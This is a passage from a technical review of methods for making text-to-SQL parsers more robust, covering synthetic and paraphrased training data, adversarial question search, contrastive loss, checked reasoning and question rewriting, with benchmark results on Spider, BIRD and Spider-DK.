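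In the invented training set, the same idea would give each birth-date question nine times the weight of an age question. For a model that adds up its cues, this has the same effect as balancing the data.

Real parsers would be harder to fix this way. Somebody would have to define the groups, and many combinations of phrase and column may have only one example. The methods that infer the groups rely on the first model's mistakes on its training data. RAT-SQL + GAP missed only two of its 125 training questions about domain knowledge, so the first model's training would have to stop earlier. Extra weight also doesn't prevent memorising, as the experiment on photographs of blond celebrities showed.

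Text-to-SQL research has since gone in other directions. Fu and colleagues reviewed fine-tuning methods in November 2026 and found three main kinds: larger training sets, auxiliary tasks such as schema linking, and rewards or preferences based on running the queries.

### Adding synthetic questions

OmniSQL, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fine-tuned on 2.5 million artificial examples, is the largest test of whether more data helps. Zhang and colleagues report that it scored 76.1% on Spider-DK, compared with 70.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B without fine-tuning and 73.6% after fine-tuning on about 18,000 ordinary Spider and BIRD examples. The much larger dataset therefore added at most about 13 correct answers out of 535 over the smaller one. The comparison is rough because the systems prepared the schema differently.

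Variety may matter more than quantity. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2SQL-Flow*, start from the queries in existing datasets and produce new ones in five steps:

1. Software ranks additional databases by their number of tables, columns and links between tables, and picks some at even intervals from simple to complex.
2. A language model rewrites existing queries, for instance by changing the sort order, adding a subquery or replacing a sum with an average.
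3. Software runs the new queries and discards those that fail.
4. A language model writes a question for each remaining query, and a further check removes mismatched pairs.
5. A language model adds written reasoning.

The result is 75,386 examples with much more varied SQL than the originals:

| Training set | Examples | With a subquery (%) | With `GROUP BY` (%) | Conditions per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
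| Spider | 8,659 | 15.6 | 22.6 | 0.86 |
| New examples based on Spider | 30,502 | 40.1 | 37.7 | 1.84 |
| BIRD | 9,428 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 1.25 |
| New examples based on BIRD | 33,163 | 36.3 | 29.9 | 2.36 |

Models trained on these examples did better than models trained on the same number of OmniSQL examples. That supports the case for variety, but the new examples were derived from the Spider and BIRD training sets, so they probably resemble the Spider and BIRD tests more closely, which could also explain the result.

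Varied SQL also doesn't quite address the age-order problem. The parser needs to see the same phrase paired with both `ORDER BY age DESC` and `ORDER BY birth_date ASC`, which have nearly the same structure. A language model that writes a question for the second query might well produce "sorted by date of birth, earliest first". That question is correct, but a parser can answer it without knowing that older people have earlier birth dates.

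### Adding paraphrases

Adding paraphrases varies the wording of the questions instead. Dave and colleagues recommend SQL2NL, which gives a language model the reference query and schema and asks for differently worded questions that don't repeat the names in the schema. Software and human reviewers then check that the meaning is the same. SQL2NL's evaluation measures how much accuracy existing systems lose on such questions, but not how much training on them would help.

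Paraphrases should help most with rare wordings, such as "nation" for `country`. They can't correct a skewed pairing by themselves. Writing every question in ten wordings would turn 90 age questions and ten birth-date questions into 900 and 100, in the same proportion. The extra birth-date questions might still help if the network needs a minimum number of exceptions to learn the rule.

Lu, Z.L. and colleagues found that models solve arithmetic problems better in common words, and they give the opposite advice, favouring training on common wordings. Both could be right, since common wordings may teach a task more efficiently, but a parser must also learn from rare ones to serve users who phrase things unusually.

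### Searching for wordings that fail

Parsers already handle many random paraphrases. *Beyond Static Rules* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a system that looks for the ones a parser gets wrong. It starts with a question the parser answers correctly. A language model predicts what might make the parser fail and changes the question or schema to match, and a check then tests whether the correct answer is unchanged. If the parser now fails, SAGE records a general description of the weakness and uses it to guide later attempts.

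On Spider, SAGE made OmniSQL fail on 61% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with 40% for a fixed list of known weaknesses taken from Dr.Spider and similar tests. SAGE therefore found problems that the experts' list missed, although it started from that list.

These percentages count every question on which at least one of SAGE's attempts made the model fail, so they are not ordinary failure rates. SAGE needed about eight attempts for each failure. The target models' output was also partly random, so some models might have failed on the original question if asked it eight times.

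Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 1,500 of the altered questions, but they report that this only partly corrected its weaknesses. The approach is still promising because nobody has to know the fault in advance. It is also the only one here that could plausibly find the age-order problem by itself, since replacing an `age` column with birth dates is a change to the schema.

### Training on right and wrong queries

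During training, SQLoom compares a set of correct outputs with a set of wrong ones that differ in one place. Fu and colleagues use this comparison because a single wrong sort direction can ruin a query but contributes little to the ordinary loss, since it is only one token among many.

For the French singers, it would work roughly like this:

1. A language model matches each phrase in the question to a piece of the query, here "from oldest to youngest" to `ORDER BY birth_date ASC`.
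2. It proposes up to three similar but wrong alternatives, such as `DESC`. Software ranks them by how often the parser makes that mistake.
3. Software runs both queries and keeps the wrong one only if its result is different. If the original database can't separate them, the software generates others that might.
4. Training makes the correct version more probable relative to the wrong one, but only at the tokens in question.

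The additional loss is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\sum_{y \in P} e^{\beta r(y)}}{\sum_{y \in P \cup N} e^{\beta r(y)}}$$

where $P$ is the set of correct outputs and $N$ the set of wrong ones. The number $r(y)$ is the logarithm of how much more probable the parser now makes the relevant tokens of $y$ than it did after a first round of ordinary training. The constant $\beta$ is 0.1. With one correct and one wrong query the loss starts at 0.69, and it falls as `ASC` gains on `DESC`.

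When the choice is between two tokens, SQLoom's penalty on wrong queries is similar to ordinary training, because raising the probability of `ASC` already lowers that of `DESC`. The penalty mainly gives that choice more weight. It makes a bigger difference when several queries are correct, because ordinary training lowers the probability of every query except the reference, while SQLoom penalises only those known to be wrong.

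SQLoom also compares queries for edited questions. For example, if a question asking for the number of courses is edited to count only courses with a lab section, the query has to join another table, and a course with two lab sections then appears twice in the result. The correct query counts distinct courses, while the wrong one adds the join but still counts rows.

When Fu and colleagues replaced the contrasts with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, accuracy fell by 8.8 points on Spider's test set and by 10.3 points on BIRD. But they don't report this comparison for Spider-DK, so it's unclear whether the contrasts help specifically with domain knowledge or raise all scores equally. The solved examples that SQLoom receives in its last stage added only 0.7 to 2.1 points on Spider's test set, though they could matter more on Spider-DK.

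This training seems unlikely to correct the phrase rule, for two reasons. First, the edits change the question and the query but not the database, so they would teach a parser to reverse the sort order when the phrase changes, which parsers could already do. Second, SQLoom selects alternatives partly by the mistakes the parser makes in training, and a parser that has memorised its few birth-date questions makes no mistakes on them.

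Training with this method took 10.8 hours on one graphics card, 2.3 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and required 38,000 calls to GPT-4. Once trained, the parser takes only 0.42 seconds to answer a question.

### Training on checked reasoning

VCoT-SQL has the clearest ablation results on Spider-DK. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write out, clause by clause, the reasoning behind each query in the Spider and BIRD training sets. Because the model could see the reference query, it sometimes produced the right SQL after reasoning that didn't support it. Software therefore discarded any example whose final query gave the wrong result, or whose reasoning mentioned the reference query or didn't discuss the tables and columns used. About 9,100 of the 18,100 examples remained.

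The table gives execution accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Training | Spider | Spider-DK | Spider-Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 70.9 | 80.9 |
| Original Spider and BIRD examples | 82.6 | 73.6 | 79.5 |
| With unchecked reasoning | 84.4 | 73.5 | 79.9 |
| With checked reasoning | 85.3 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| With checked reasoning and a trained validator | 85.7 | 77.2 | 83.3 |

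Training on unchecked reasoning improved the score on ordinary Spider questions but not on Spider-DK. Checking the reasoning added 3.3 points on Spider-DK, or about 18 questions, but only 0.9 on Spider. A model trained on sound reasoning may rely less on shortcuts, or the gain may have come from the checks also removing training examples with faulty reference queries. Comparing training on the checked examples with training on plain question–query pairs from the same 9,100 examples would help to separate these explanations.

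Fine-tuning on the original examples slightly lowered the score on Spider-Realistic, where users mostly don't name the columns. We would expect this if Spider teaches models to rely on column names, but the difference is only about seven questions.

The validator is a second model that corrects the finished query. To train it, Zhang and colleagues had a language model add specified kinds of errors to correct queries, such as a wrong column or condition, and then write reasoning that repairs them. The final training set had 947 examples. On BIRD, the validator corrected 1.83% of all queries and broke 0.20%.

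On Spider-DK, the trained validator added only 0.2 to 0.5 points, or one to three questions, depending on the model that wrote the queries. The team's categories of planted errors don't include sort direction, so the validator may have seen few such errors in training. Without special training, DeepSeek-Coder lowered its own Spider-DK score by 5.4 points when used as a validator, because it tended to write a new query instead of correcting the old one. GPT-5.4 did much better in the same role, also without special training, so a stronger general model may help more here than a specialised small one.

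### Rewriting the question before the parser sees it

The last remedy changes the question rather than the parser. *SQLSpace* describes each example by 187 yes-or-no features, such as whether the question contains nested conditions or repeats exact column names. GPT-4o decides which features apply, and it agreed with people 73% of the time.

Grouping the Spider and BIRD development questions by these features gave 14 clusters, and accuracy varied widely between them. GPT-4o answered 87.8% of questions correctly in a cluster of simple filters on one column, but 27.4% in a cluster with complicated conditions and technical terms. Almost all the questions in the second cluster come from BIRD, so faulty reference answers in BIRD may account for part of the difference.

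To use this on new questions, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict from the features whether a parser will fail. If it predicts failure, GPT-4o rewrites the question to remove the feature most closely linked to errors. The table gives execution accuracy on BIRD in per cent:

| Question given to the parser | CodeGemma-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.2 | 23.5 |
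| One rewrite | 31.9 | 24.3 |
| Three rewrites, counted as correct if any of them works | 37.7 | 30.8 |

One rewrite led to about a dozen more correct answers out of 1,534 questions. The last row looks better, but a user wouldn't know which of the three answers to trust.

Rewriting questions could help with birth dates if "from oldest to youngest" became "with the earliest birth date first". But the rewriting model would then have to supply the domain knowledge, and a model that can do that could probably write the SQL as well.

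Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest that a model should ask the user when it lacks context. That would suit ambiguous requests, such as the one for "average attendance for all stadiums". It wouldn't help with the phrase rule. In the invented example, that rule gives the wrong sort direction a probability of 0.9, so a system that asks only when the parser's confidence is low wouldn't ask the user.
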